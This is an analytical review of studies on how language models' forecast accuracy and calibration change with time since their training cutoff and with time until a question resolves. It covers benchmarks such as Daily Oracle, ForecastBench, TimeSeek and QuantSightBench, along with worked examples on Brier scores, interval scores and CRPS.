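There is strong evidence that forecast error rises abruptly at the training cutoff. When Li, Wang and colleagues plotted Brier scores by quarter, GPT-5.1's score rose by about 0.13 at its cutoff of September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose by about 0.17 around its approximate cutoff of January 2025. Human scores on the earlier and later questions differed by only 0.011 (0.232 against 0.243), so a general rise in question difficulty is unlikely to explain these increases.

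The researchers had told both models to reason step by step and to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. They mainly wanted to test whether such an instruction can make a model forget, and it can't. The instruction closed about half of the average gap between earlier and later questions, but all nine models still had a gap. Without the instruction, the jumps would probably have been larger. However, the two models may be unusual. Under the same instructions, the average gap was 0.097 for the three models trained to reason at length and 0.067 for the other six.

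Their comparison of the two models on the same questions is more convincing because a step is visible in its two-by-two design.

| | Questions from October to December 2024 | Later questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, cutoff September 2024 | 0.204 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, cutoff around January 2025 | 0.136 | 0.23 |

DeepSeek's score worsened by 0.094 once the questions passed its training cutoff. The questions were already past GPT-5.1's cutoff, and its score worsened by 0.006. The difference, about 0.09, estimates the step at the cutoff that neither a skill term nor a difficulty term can explain. This estimate is smaller than the jumps in the quarterly charts, but those jumps may include some chance variation.

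GPT-5.1 did almost as well on questions from 2025 as on those from the first three months after its cutoff. Human scores suggest that the later questions were no easier, so the two results are also weak evidence that its foresight declined slowly, if at all. There are too few questions to rule out a modest decline.

Daily Oracle follows models for longer, over five years. Dai and colleagues report that between the start and end of that period, average accuracy fell from 64.7 to 50.7 percent on true-or-false questions (13.9 percentage points, a relative drop of 21.55 percent) and from 58.3 to 51.7 percent on multiple-choice questions (6.6 points, a relative drop of 11.33 percent). The period includes long stretches before the models' cutoffs, when a model could remember the answer, so these declines combine worse recall with worse forecasting.

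The yearly figures for three of the models help to separate the two. Here they are as percentages of correct answers.

| Model and cutoff | Question type | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, September 2021 | True or false | 62.9 | 60.1 | 59.4 | 57.1 | 56.1 |
| | Multiple choice | 50.3 | 50.4 | 44.4 | 41.5 | 43.1 |
| GPT-4, April 2023 | True or false | 69.7 | 66.4 | 60.4 | 60.5 | 56.9 |
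| | Multiple choice | 70.6 | 70.6 | 66.8 | 56.4 | 51.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, April 2024 | True or false | 81.2 | 79.9 | 78.1 | 74.4 | 64.3 |
| | Multiple choice | 76.9 | 77.7 | 74.3 | 69.4 | 61.8 |

GPT-3.5 is the only model with a known cutoff and several full years of results after it. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell 6 points between 2021 and 2022. Between 2022 and 2024, when none of the outcomes could have been in its training data, its accuracy fell 1.3 points on multiple-choice questions and 3.3 points on true-or-false questions. This looks like a sharp drop around the cutoff followed by a slow decline.

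Even the gentle slope may not be due to distance from the cutoff. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell by 3.7 and 5.0 points between 2022 and 2023, although both years lie within its training data. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only 2.3 and 2.9 points, although both years came after its cutoff. Either the 2023 questions were harder or Claude's training data contained less about that year. GPT-3.5's accuracy also had less room to fall, because it was closer to chance.

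Sparser training data about recent events would be enough to explain Claude's figures. If Claude got a true-or-false question right whenever it remembered the outcome, and 60 percent of the time otherwise, its accuracy in 2020, 2022 and 2023 would mean that it remembered 53, 45 and 36 percent of the outcomes, with no change in its ability to forecast. Dai and colleagues likewise attribute the gradual decline before the cutoff to sparse coverage of recent news. This explanation fits the gradual cutoffs that Pęzik and colleagues found.

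Dai and colleagues also compare the average yearly decline before and after each cutoff, and conclude that many models decline more steeply afterwards. The decline was steeper in six of ten comparisons, which covered five models on two question types each. GPT-4's yearly decline steepened from 4.2 percent before the cutoff to 18.5 percent after it on multiple-choice questions, but slowed from 5.8 percent to 2.0 percent on true-or-false questions.

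For two of the five models, the later figure can't measure how fast performance declines after the cutoff. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had only eight months of questions after its cutoff, and Gemma 2 2B had five. A year-over-year comparison for those months uses questions from before the cutoff as its baseline, so it compares forecasts with answers the model could have learned in training. Claude's post-cutoff declines of about 12 percent therefore mostly reflect the drop at the cutoff itself.

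Fitting a straight line across the cutoff can make a one-time loss of accuracy there look like a steady decline. Suppose a model's Brier score is 0.11 on questions from six months before its cutoff and 0.24 on questions from both 6 and 18 months after it. A line fitted to these three points rises by about 0.005 a month and predicts a score of 0.33 at 30 months, much worse than always forecasting 50 percent. If the whole loss happened at the cutoff, the score at 30 months would still be 0.24. A confidence correction that made the same mistake would leave the model badly underconfident on distant questions.

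The step is weak evidence about calibration, because a forecaster who lowers their confidence as soon as their memories run out also gets a worse Brier score, as their forecasts lose resolution. Li, Wang and colleagues would have to report confidence and accuracy separately before and after the cutoff to show whether the models lowered their confidence in this way.

### When the prompt supplies recent information

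If forecasts get worse with distance from the cutoff because the model's information is old, newer documents should remove much of the decline. Dai and colleagues tested this with a news archive. For each question, a search program picked the five most relevant articles published up to a date that the researchers varied. Only the age of the information changed, so differences in model skill or question difficulty can't explain the results.

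Mixtral 8x7B did better on true-or-false questions as the date limit on its articles moved closer to the resolution date. Its accuracy dropped soon after each limit, relative to a version that could use articles up to the day before resolution. Missing news therefore lowers accuracy. Part of the gain came from fewer refusals, though, because Dai and colleagues count a refusal as a wrong answer. Mixtral declined to answer 14 to 28 percent of questions without articles and 3 to 15 percent with them.

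Refusals, which at least warn the user in a way that confident wrong answers don't, also inflate the headline decline. The two models that refused most often, Mixtral 8x7B and the smaller Mistral 7B, account for about 40 percent of the average fall in true-or-false accuracy between 2020 and 2024. Dai and colleagues show that accuracy still declines when they exclude refusals.

Old documents sometimes made forecasts worse. Llama 3 8B could do worse with articles from before its cutoff than with none, and better with articles from after it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse with the archive than without it, perhaps because the information it had learned in training was already better than that in the five articles.

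Even when models were given articles published up to the day before a question resolved, their accuracy kept falling over the years. Dai and colleagues attribute this to outdated internal representations, meaning that a model with old training data handles recent language and context less well. In their last experiment, they gave each model the article from which the question came, which turns the task into reading comprehension. Accuracy rose to around 90 percent for most models but still tended to decline over the years, which leaves room for another explanation.

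Because the article contains the answer, the decline can't be due to the model getting worse at prediction. The model's representations might be outdated, or it might rely on an old belief instead of the new article. But the questions or articles may also have become harder to understand. That would contribute to the closed-book decline too, and some of the apparent effect of distance would then be unrelated to the cutoff.

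HouseholdBench provides even more information about current conditions. Each prompt describes a household, gives its recent answers to the same survey, and lists growth, inflation, unemployment and interest rates for the previous four quarters. The model might have to predict next month's employment status from this month's. Little of the forecast depends on what happened between the cutoff and the interview, so the performance of a model that uses the prompt well should stay level as time since the cutoff grows. There is also no sudden change at the cutoff to detect, because a respondent's answers are unlikely to be in the training data, a reason Huang and colleagues also suggest.

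The test is milder than "after the cutoff" suggests, because it sorts answers by the date on which the survey data came out. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York releases the main part of its Survey of Consumer Expectations nine months after the interviews, so an answer released in July 2026 dates from about October 2025. That is eight months before the cutoff of Claude Fable 5.1, one of the models tested. The model can't have seen the answer, but its training data may well include the economic news of October 2025. Other surveys appear much sooner, and the monthly employment survey is usually out within weeks.

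Huang and colleagues also found that the models predicted the most common outcome, usually no change, too often. In one task, half of the unemployed workers were still unemployed a month later, but three leading models predicted this for 94 to 100 percent of them. GPT-6 Astra chose the most common outcome for every case in five of the nine categorical tasks.

This resembles the frozen-world assumption, but a well-informed forecaster could make the same guesses. An unemployed worker can stay unemployed, find a job or stop looking. If nearly all unemployed workers have a 50 percent chance of staying unemployed, that is the best single guess for each of them. On these tasks the models gave only their guesses, so the results don't show whether the models were 50 or 99 percent sure.

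When the models did give probabilities, they instead predicted too much change. They had to predict the probabilities that a household would report for outcomes such as different rates of inflation. Households repeated their previous report exactly in about 27 percent of cases, and no model beat simply copying that report. The models also predicted too much change in some hypothetical cases. The median household would spend or donate 5 percent of a permanent rise in its income, while the three leading models predicted 30 to 40 percent. The evidence for a general bias towards the status quo is therefore weak.

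### Where the questions come from

The apparent conflict between the two studies with Metaculus questions comes from their different comparisons. Li, Wang and colleagues compare questions on either side of a cutoff. In their main results, Yuan and colleagues test each model only on questions from after its cutoff, so those results can't show a change at the cutoff itself. The real disagreement is with Daily Oracle, where accuracy keeps falling.

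Dai and colleagues also tried their approach on human-written questions from five forecasting sites, going back to 2020, and removed some so that yes and no answers were equally common. Unlike in their earlier test, accuracy fluctuated from month to month without a clear trend, both on the 12,438 unfiltered questions and on the 3,232 that had passed an earlier quality filter.

They attribute the result to the questions. In a random sample of 50 unfiltered questions, only 28 percent were well defined, and the mix of topics shifted over the years. The filtered set also had only about 26 questions a month before October 2022. With so few, monthly accuracy has a standard error of about 10 points, so the chart would not show a decline of 3 points a year. Fitting a trend to all 12,438 questions could reveal a decline of that size, but they don't report doing so.

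Questions that language models write also have problems. Dai and colleagues had a model score each question on seven criteria, including whether anyone could have known the answer before the article appeared. Four people who checked a sample agreed on that criterion barely more often than chance. One published example asks how many US states the path of the April 2024 solar eclipse would cross, which astronomers could have answered years earlier. Such a question tests knowledge, and its answer should not change with distance from the training cutoff.

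The model used to prepare the questions may also affect the trend. Accuracy began to fall faster around September 2021 in all the models, including those with much later cutoffs. Because the date is the same for every model, distance from each model's own cutoff can't explain the change. Dai and colleagues suggest that training collections contain more text from before that date, or that websites have since blocked the programs that collect it. But September 2021 is also the cutoff of GPT-3.5, which they used to summarise the articles and filter the questions for most of the period. GPT-3.5 may have filtered questions differently when its training data covered the events.

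The change in accuracy after the cutoff also depends on the type of question. Some questions in Daily Oracle concern small details, such as which baseball player will go on the injured list before a particular game. A model could do well on these only if the outcome was in its training data, so accuracy should fall towards chance at the cutoff and then stay there. General knowledge and base rates can help with questions about slower-moving matters at any distance from the cutoff.

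A model whose accuracy starts near chance will look stable whatever the questions. Gemma 2 2B declined the least of the eight models on true-or-false questions, which Dai and colleagues attribute to its recent cutoff. But it started at only 59 percent, and guessing would score about 50 percent, so it could hardly have lost more than 9 points.

The same limitation more severely affects the accuracy levels reported by Yuan and colleagues. Their models run from GPT-2, with a cutoff of December 2017, to OLMo 2, with a cutoff of December 2023, and none has much more than 7 billion parameters. GPT-2 XL answered 67 percent of 401 yes-or-no questions correctly, including 71 percent of the 145 that came after December 2023. Its accuracy on the 256 earlier questions was about 65 percent, so it did 6 points better on questions at least six years beyond its cutoff, with a standard error of about 5 points.

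A model from 2017 is unlikely to have had more insight into 2024 than into 2020. Before Dai and colleagues balanced their filtered set of forecasting-site questions, 64 percent of the questions in it had the answer no. If the Metaculus questions were similar, a model that answered no to almost everything would be right about two thirds of the time at any distance from its cutoff.

The tests of dates and confidence are no more sensitive. Yuan and colleagues score errors in predicted dates on a scale from 0 to 1. An error of 100 days scores 0.99, so errors of four months and four years get nearly the same score. Nearly every model scored close to 1 at every distance from the cutoff.

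The confidence measure compares each model with a target calculated from the Metaculus crowd's final forecast. The target is 50 percent when the crowd was undecided, but only 73 percent when it was completely sure and right. A model that was equally sure and right would score worse than one that said 73 percent. A flat line on this measure therefore doesn't show that the models' confidence kept pace with their accuracy.

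## Time left until the question resolves

When a model can search the news, the months since its training cutoff matter less, and most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the time left until the question resolves. Its Brier score should improve as the resolution date approaches. As with distance from the cutoff, a worse score on questions further from resolution isn't in itself a fault.

### Perfect calibration with a worsening score

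Suppose a question opens 100 days before it resolves, and it resolves yes if the copper price is higher on the last day than on the first. The price follows a random walk without a trend. Ben sees the current price every day, knows how much it usually moves, and states exactly the right probability $p$, so he is calibrated at every lead time.

A calibrated forecaster's expected Brier score is the average of $p(1-p)$. Here the average of $p$ is one half. The average of $p^2$ is the chance that two independent futures, both starting from the current price, would both end higher. With $L$ days left, the two end points have a correlation of $1-L/100$, and Ben's expected score is

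$$\frac{1}{4}-\frac{1}{2\pi}\arcsin\left(1-\frac{L}{100}\right).$$

Ann sees every price a week late and allows for the delay, so she is calibrated too. Her expected score on any day equals Ben's expected score seven days earlier.

| Days left | Ben, current price | Ann, week-old price | Ann's score compared with Ben's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.210 | 0.221 | 5% higher |
| 50 | 0.167 | 0.179 | 8% higher |
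| 25 | 0.115 | 0.131 | 14% higher |
| 10 | 0.072 | 0.094 | 31% higher |
| 1 | 0.023 | 0.064 | 185% higher |

Ann's forecasts keep improving as the question nears resolution, and they beat a constant 50 percent forecast, which scores 0.25 every day, by a growing margin. But they also trail Ben's by a growing margin, even though her delay never changes. Whether her forecasts seem to get better or worse therefore depends on the benchmark.

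The average of $p(1-p)$ also gives a simple test of real forecasts. At each lead time, this average should be close to the observed Brier score. If the Brier score rises faster with lead time than the average does, the forecaster is too confident about distant questions.

### Models and market prices

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, a running test that uses questions from Kalshi, a US exchange where people trade contracts on future events. Every model receives the current market prices and the same news, which a separate search program finds. The results cover 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025, three quarters of them in sports.

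Brier scores generally improved for both the models and the market as resolution approached. Several leading models scored better than the market price at long lead times, but the market was ahead near the end. Yang and colleagues suggest that models are good at combining general knowledge when there is little news, while traders react faster when news breaks. Some sports markets also stay open during the game, so Yang and colleagues leave forecasts from the last three hours out of their main comparison of models.

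Slow reaction to news can't be the whole explanation, because the prompt includes the market price. A model could match the market's accuracy by copying that price, so a model that does worse must be moving away from it. Yang and colleagues found that, on contracts that resolved yes, most models gave less extreme probabilities than the market. Llama 4 Scout rarely went near 100 percent, even when the market did.

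This caution worsens a model's score by a larger percentage as resolution approaches, because more prices move close to 0 or 100 percent. If the market price is exactly right, a model that moves 10 percentage points towards 50 percent adds 0.01 to its expected Brier score, whatever the price. That makes its score 4 percent worse than the market's on a 60 percent question and 34 percent worse on a 97 percent question.

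Over all lead times beyond three hours, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184 and the market 0.187, each with a margin of error of 0.006. GPT-5's ECE was lower than the market's, at 0.042 compared with 0.069. The ECE figures combine all these lead times, so they don't show whether GPT-5 was as well calibrated a month ahead as a day ahead.

### Lead time shrinks while elapsed time grows

Prophet Arena collects several forecasts of the same event from each model, with each new forecast made halfway between the previous one and the close. If the first comes 16 days before the close, the next come 8, 4, 2 and 1 days before it. Each passing day moves one day from the lead time to the elapsed time, so the total distance from the training cutoff to the close stays the same.

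A chart of these forecasts by lead time therefore mixes two opposite effects. Suppose each month of lead time $L$ adds $k_L$ to the Brier score and each month of elapsed time $E$ adds $k_E$. With a fixed total distance $T=L+E$, the score is

$$a+k_LL+k_EE=(a+k_ET)+(k_L-k_E)L.$$

The slope on the chart is $k_L-k_E$. If each month of lead time worsens the score by 0.010 and each month of elapsed time worsens it by 0.004, the slope is only 0.006 per month. Someone who used that slope to compare two questions asked on the same day, one resolving six months after the other, would expect a difference of 0.036 instead of 0.060.

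If search fully replaced the missing news, $k_E$ would be zero and the chart would show the true effect of lead time. But Dai and colleagues found that accuracy declined over the years even when models had articles from the day before resolution, so $k_E$ may well be above zero. For a closed-book model, $k_L$ and $k_E$ should be about equal, since it has the same information about the event every day. Its line on the chart should be flat, which would be easy to misread as evidence that lead time doesn't matter.

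The mix of questions can also distort such a chart, because an event that opens two days before it resolves contributes only to the short lead times. The distortion could be large, since some subjects are much harder than others. On the Polymarket questions that Li and colleagues used, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.123 on weather and 0.205 on sports. If the short lead times contained only weather questions and the long ones only sports questions, the chart would show a rise of 0.08 even if lead time had no effect.

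### The same markets at five points in their lives

Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, avoided that second problem by following the same 150 Kalshi markets from opening to close. They asked ten models for forecasts at five points in each market's life, both with and without web search, and withheld the market price. The search returned only results from before the forecast date. The five points were set as fractions of a market's life, which ranged from 2 to 337 days, so the time left at each point varied between markets. In the median market, which lasted 89 days, the forecasts came with about 88, 67, 45, 22 and 1 days left.

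With search, Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score was 17 percent lower than the market's just after the market opened and 83 percent higher just before it closed. Three other models also beat the market at the start, but none of the four did at the end. Lee and colleagues describe this as a decline in performance, but their measure compares each model with a market whose forecasts are also improving.

Forecasts made without search can help separate the two. A closed-book model's score should stay roughly level, for the reason given above. The next table shows the other scores as fractions of the ten closed-book models' average score at each point, calculated from the skill scores in the paper.

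| Share of the market's life that has passed | Models without search | Models with search | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 25% | 1 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| 75% | 1 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 1 | 0.64 | 0.30 |

If the closed-book score stayed level, the models with search improved by about a third between opening and close, while the market improved by about two thirds. The paper's overall scores fit this assumption. The market's overall score was 0.61 times the closed-book score, which is the ratio a level closed-book score would give. If the market had stayed level and the closed-book models had got worse, the ratio would have been 0.53.

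Search seems to have contributed little to the models' good results at the start. Closed-book models were nearly as accurate as the market then, and GPT-5.2 did slightly better without search than with it. Later information leaking through the date filter is therefore unlikely to explain the early results, because a leak should have given the models with search a large advantage when most of the relevant events had not yet happened. The market's early prices may have been poor, since few people had traded.

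Search improved every model's forecasts on economic data and sports, but made seven of the ten models' forecasts on politics worse. GPT-5.2 almost matched the market on politics without search, but with search its Brier score was 48 percent higher than the market's. On such questions, a long time since the training cutoff could remain a problem even for a model that can read today's news.

The models also did best when the market price was near 50 percent. Seven of the ten beat the market when its price was between 40 and 60 percent, and all ten did much worse than the market when its price was below 10 or above 90 percent. This may partly reflect the market's age, because a new market with few trades can sit near 50 percent until someone has a reason to move it. Lee and colleagues give no margins of error, and 150 markets are too few to separate the effect of a market's age from that of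 its price.

### ForecastBench

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a continuing test that takes some of its questions from prediction sites and generates others from data series, such as the number of protests in a country. For each data question, the forecaster gives probabilities on the same day for eight resolution dates, from 7 days to 10 years ahead. The time elapsed since the training cutoff is the same for all eight, so it can't explain differences between their scores.

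Karger and colleagues compared the forecasts of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model of 2024, with the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments.

| Lead time | Forecasts | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Brier score | Superforecasters, Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 106 | 0.093 | 0.076 |
| 30 days | 112 | 0.163 | 0.121 |
| 90 days | 110 | 0.151 | 0.172 |
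| 180 days | 169 | 0.110 | 0.082 |

Both scores are worse at 30 days than at 7, but better again at 180 days. As with deadline questions, changing the resolution date changes the question, and some questions may have become easier as the date moved further away.

The 180-day row also contains about 60 more forecasts than the others, so it can't cover the same questions. If those extra forecasts were easy and averaged 0.03, Claude's score on the rest would be about 0.153, almost the same as at 90 days. The 90-day row has only about 110 forecasts, so Claude's lead there could also be chance.

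The table breaks down only the Brier score by lead time, not the stated probabilities or the share of questions that resolved yes, so it can't show whether Claude's confidence fell at the right rate or whether its forecasts beat a constant base rate. Karger and colleagues publish the individual forecasts, so anyone could compare the average of $p(1-p)$ with the Brier score in each row.

### Newer systems

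Models have improved a good deal since 2024. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the best systems 0.017 Brier points behind superforecasters and estimated that they would catch up around November 2026. They appear to have caught up sooner. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first named entry to rank above superforecasters on questions from prediction sites.

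These systems can search and use other tools, and Cassi's combines forecasts from several models. Cassi makes no final calibration correction because, according to Bastani and colleagues, it found that current models are already broadly well calibrated. The July results don't include calibration figures or a breakdown by lead time.

The rankings may also reflect accuracy at short lead times more than at long ones. Seventeen entries ranked above superforecasters in a preliminary ranking on data questions. An entry usually appears in that ranking about ten days after its first forecasts, when only its 7-day questions have resolved. It joins the main ranking after 50 days, when its 30-day questions have resolved but its 90-day questions have not. Entries that have been in the test longer have results at longer lead times, but the published rankings combine all lead times.

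The comparison with people is also indirect, because the Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasts in 2024 and the newest models have answered different questions. To compare them, the institute adjusts each Brier score for question difficulty. For questions from prediction sites, it estimates difficulty from the market's own Brier score, as its *How well can large language models predict the future?* explains. For data questions, it uses a statistical model with one term for each forecaster and one for each question. This adjustment is sensible for a ranking, but it removes much of the extra difficulty of distant questions, so the adjusted scores can't show how quickly accuracy falls with lead time. The institute planned a new round of superforecasts for autumn 2026.

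### A constant base rate as the benchmark

Unlike a constant base rate, a market price becomes harder to beat as a question nears resolution. Li and colleagues tested Claude models on Polymarket questions without access to current news, and the models slightly outperformed the constant base rate.

The analysis doesn't split results by time to resolution. The markets had already closed when the models were given the questions, so there was no fixed asking date before the outcome from which to measure lead time. The results describe how well closed-book models guess past events, which is a poor guide to how a model with search would perform one week or six months ahead.

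Li and colleagues varied the minimum gap between the training cutoff and the questions they counted, from 0 to 360 days. The Opus models' Brier score stayed between 0.180 and 0.195. This suggests total distance had little effect over that range, but the test is weak because the same distant questions appear in every version. Removing the nearest questions changes the average only slightly unless there are many of them and they are much easier than the rest.

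Li and colleagues also found that the models made more similar errors on later events. The average correlation of squared errors on individual questions between pairs of Claude models rose from 0.53 to 0.75. The researchers suggest that the models hedge in the same way when they don't know an outcome. If so, averaging forecasts from several Claude models would remove little of the error on unfamiliar events, even if their agreement looked reassuring.

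### Markets and experts over longer periods

Human forecasts can be biased at long lead times. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, found that market prices were reasonably well calibrated close to expiry but too close to 50 percent for more distant events, with likely events priced too low and unlikely ones too high.

Their explanation is that a trade ties up money until the market closes. Suppose a trader thinks an event is 95 percent likely and could earn 10 percent a year elsewhere. She would pay at most 86 cents for a contract that pays a dollar in a year. She would bet against the event only if the price rose above about 95 cents. She has no reason to trade between those prices, so a price of 88 cents can persist even though she thinks it is too low.

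A model could therefore beat the market on distant questions without any better information about them. If events priced at 86 percent happen 95 percent of the time, a forecaster who says 95 percent gets a Brier score about 15 percent lower than the market's. That improvement is almost as large as Claude Opus 4.5's advantage at the start of the TimeSeek markets. The market's bias probably doesn't explain Claude's result, though, because Claude did best on prices near 50 percent and lost to the market on prices near 0 or 100 percent, where the bias should have helped it. Beating a market a year ahead is still weaker evidence of skill than beating it a day ahead.

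On PredictionBook and Metaculus, people's earlier forecasts on a question were slightly worse than their later ones, but the correlation with lead time was very small. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) examined expert forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster with lead time on the topics where specialists had no advantage at shorter range.

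The result suggests that a forecaster's skill at short range may help predict how long that skill lasts, though two topics are too few to establish a general rule. Language models have no comparable record yet. The three-year forecasts that ForecastBench collected in 2024 resolve in 2027, and the ten-year forecasts in 2034.

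## Prediction intervals and trends that break

Numerical forecasts show uncertainty more directly than probabilities for yes-or-no questions do. A model that forecasts an exchange rate or a count of infections can give a range around its best guess, and a tester can measure whether that range widens as the forecast date gets further from the training cutoff.

### Coverage, interval scores and CRPS

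A prediction interval is a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability. Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value, so 90 percent intervals should have 90 percent coverage at every distance from the training cutoff.

A forecaster could get full coverage by always giving an enormous range. The interval score prevents this by charging for width as well as for misses. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ with stated probability $1-\alpha$, the score is

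$$(u-l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\times(\text{distance by which the outcome falls outside}).$$

Lower scores are better. For a 90 percent interval, $2/\alpha$ is 20. If a forecaster gives an interval of 9,000 to 10,000 dollars for a tonne of copper and the price turns out to be 9,800, the score is the interval's width, 1,000. If the price is 10,100, it is 100 above the interval, so the score is 1,000 plus 20 times 100, or 3,000.

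Suppose an exchange rate follows a random walk, and a forecaster uses the correct 90 percent interval for one week ahead for forecasts at every distance. The table gives interval widths and scores as multiples of the standard deviation of one week's change.

| Weeks ahead | Correct interval | Coverage of the one-week interval | Average score, correct interval | Average score, one-week interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
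| 1 | ±1.6 | 90% | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 4 | ±3.3 | 59% | 8.3 | 12.5 |
| 9 | ±4.9 | 42% | 12.4 | 25.3 |
| 16 | ±6.6 | 32% | 16.5 | 39.5 |

The correct interval's score gets worse too, so the fault shows in the coverage and in the growing gap between the two scores.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) grades a whole forecast distribution. If $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the outcome will be $z$ or less, and $y$ is the outcome, then

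$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\int\left(F(z)-\mathbf{1}[z\ge y]\right)^2dz.$$

For any threshold $z$, the squared term is the Brier score for the question "Will the value be $z$ or less?" CRPS adds up these scores over every threshold, so a lower CRPS is better. When a forecaster names a single number with certainty, CRPS equals the absolute error.

### QuantSightBench

In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 language models for 90 percent prediction intervals on 1,000 questions that language models had written from news articles. One question asked for the 2025 silver supply deficit in millions of ounces. The questions resolved between September 2025 and January 2026. In the main test, the models could search about 320,000 news articles, and the latest articles supplied as background were from August 2025.

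No model reached 90 percent coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1 percent, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4 and GPT-5.4 with 75.3. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest, 61.5 percent. With 1,000 questions, chance can explain only two or three points of each model's shortfall.

If the errors followed a bell curve, Gemini's intervals would need to be about 30 percent wider, and DeepSeek's nearly twice as wide. Gemini's shortfall is about the same as using the correct six-week range for a ten-week forecast of a random walk.

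The shortfall on future events may be larger. Two of the three sample questions in the paper had public answers before September 2025. One is about the yearly climate finance that developed countries agreed in November 2024 to provide by 2035, and the other is about the death toll of an air crash in June 2025. Questions like these probably raise coverage, because a model only has to find or recall the answer.

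Recent information did not solve the problem for the stronger models. GPT-5.1's coverage was 76 to 78 percent with a short background text, depending on how long it reasoned, and 74.6 percent with search. The open models GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2 gained more from search. More reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65 to 73 percent but made little difference to GPT-5.1's.

The models also adjusted their intervals to the requested confidence level, but not by enough. When the target rose from 80 to 95 percent, three models widened their intervals, but their coverage fell further short of the target. With no target in the prompt, GPT-5.4's coverage dropped to 68 percent, so a user who asks only for "a range" can expect it to miss about a third of the time.

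Qin and Andriushchenko report that every model gave wider intervals where its estimates were further off, and take this as a sign that the models adjust to difficulty. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they divide both the width and the error by the true value, which automatically links the two. If the answer is 100, an interval from 80 to 120 has a relative width of 0.4 and no error at its midpoint. If the answer is 10, the same interval has a relative width of 4 and a relative error of 9. Plotting relative width against relative error for such cases would show an upward slope even if the model gave the same interval every time.

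In their results, coverage fell from about 86 percent when a model searched once to 65 percent when it searched five times. This is probably because models search longer on harder questions, not because the searches did harm. But the models evidently had some signal that these questions were harder, and they did not widen their intervals enough to match.

Coverage also fell for large numbers. Most models covered more than 80 percent of answers between 1 and 10, but fewer than 65 percent of answers above 100,000. Confusion about units could contribute. The paper computes the interval score on logarithms so that questions with large answers don't dominate. On this scale, a miss by a factor of two adds a penalty of 13.9 points, and answering in millions instead of single units adds about 276. If 25 in 1,000 answers had this unit error, they would account for nearly all of GPT-5.4's average score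 of 7.32, but the paper doesn't report how many did.

QuantSightBench shows that intervals are too narrow overall. It splits the results by the size of the answer, the number of searches, reasoning effort and confidence level, but not by resolution date, so it doesn't show whether the intervals fall further short of the width they should have over the five months the questions span.

### Calibration at each forecast step

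*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) tests this for a different kind of model. A time-series foundation model is a neural network trained on many series of numbers, such as electricity use and traffic speeds, to forecast a new series from its past values. Unlike a language model, it does not use news. The paper compares 14 of these models on 55 collections of series and measures calibration separately at each forecast step.

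Measuring coverage separately at each distance matters because errors at different distances can cancel. In the exchange-rate example, a forecaster who gave an interval of ±4.6 at every distance would have coverage of 100, 98, 87 and 75 percent at 1, 4, 9 and 16 weeks. The average is 90 percent, which matches the target for a 90 percent interval even though the interval never widens.

For each series, the researchers took nine forecast values. The outcome should fall below the lowest value 10 percent of the time, below the next 20 percent of the time, and so on up to 90 percent. They compared these percentages with how often the outcome actually fell below each value, then averaged the gaps. On the 21 collections with forecasts of three lengths, the gaps were larger for longer forecasts.

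| Forecast length (average number of steps) | Gap with all steps pooled | Average gap at a single step | Gap at the worst step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short (49) | 0.056 | 0.073 | 0.130 |
| Medium (491) | 0.085 | 0.125 | 0.260 |
| Long (737) | 0.097 | 0.144 | 0.297 |

The last column exaggerates the trend, because the worst of 737 steps will usually look worse than the worst of 49 by chance alone. The pooled gap doesn't have this bias, and it still rose by about 70 percent, so calibration did get worse on longer forecasts, at least for these models.

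The gaps don't show whether the ranges were too narrow or too wide, and steps differ in more than their distance. One model's forecasts of hourly traffic speeds in Seattle had a nearly perfect gap of 0.008 when pooled over the 48 hours of the forecast. At particular hours of the day, its errors reached 38 percentage points in both directions, but they cancelled out in the pooled figure.

A single correction for all steps can't remove errors of this kind, because stretching every interval to fix those that are too narrow worsens those that are already too wide. The paper proves that such a correction cannot bring the average single-step gap below half the difference between that gap and the pooled one. When the researchers fitted a correction to the earliest fifth of the forecasts and tested it on the rest, the pooled gap shrank by 37 percent and the average single-step gap by 19 percent.

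### How long a shock should last

The correct interval width also depends on whether a shock will last or fade. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested how long shocks last in language models' forecasts, using an experiment that economists had designed for people. The researchers showed each model a chart of 40 values from a series in which a fixed share of any deviation from the average carries over to the next value. The model forecast the next two values, was shown one of the actual values, and forecast again. The researchers then calculated the carry-over share that its forecasts implied.

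GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash overestimated how persistent shocks were, as people do. The estimates from the larger models, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were close to the true persistence.

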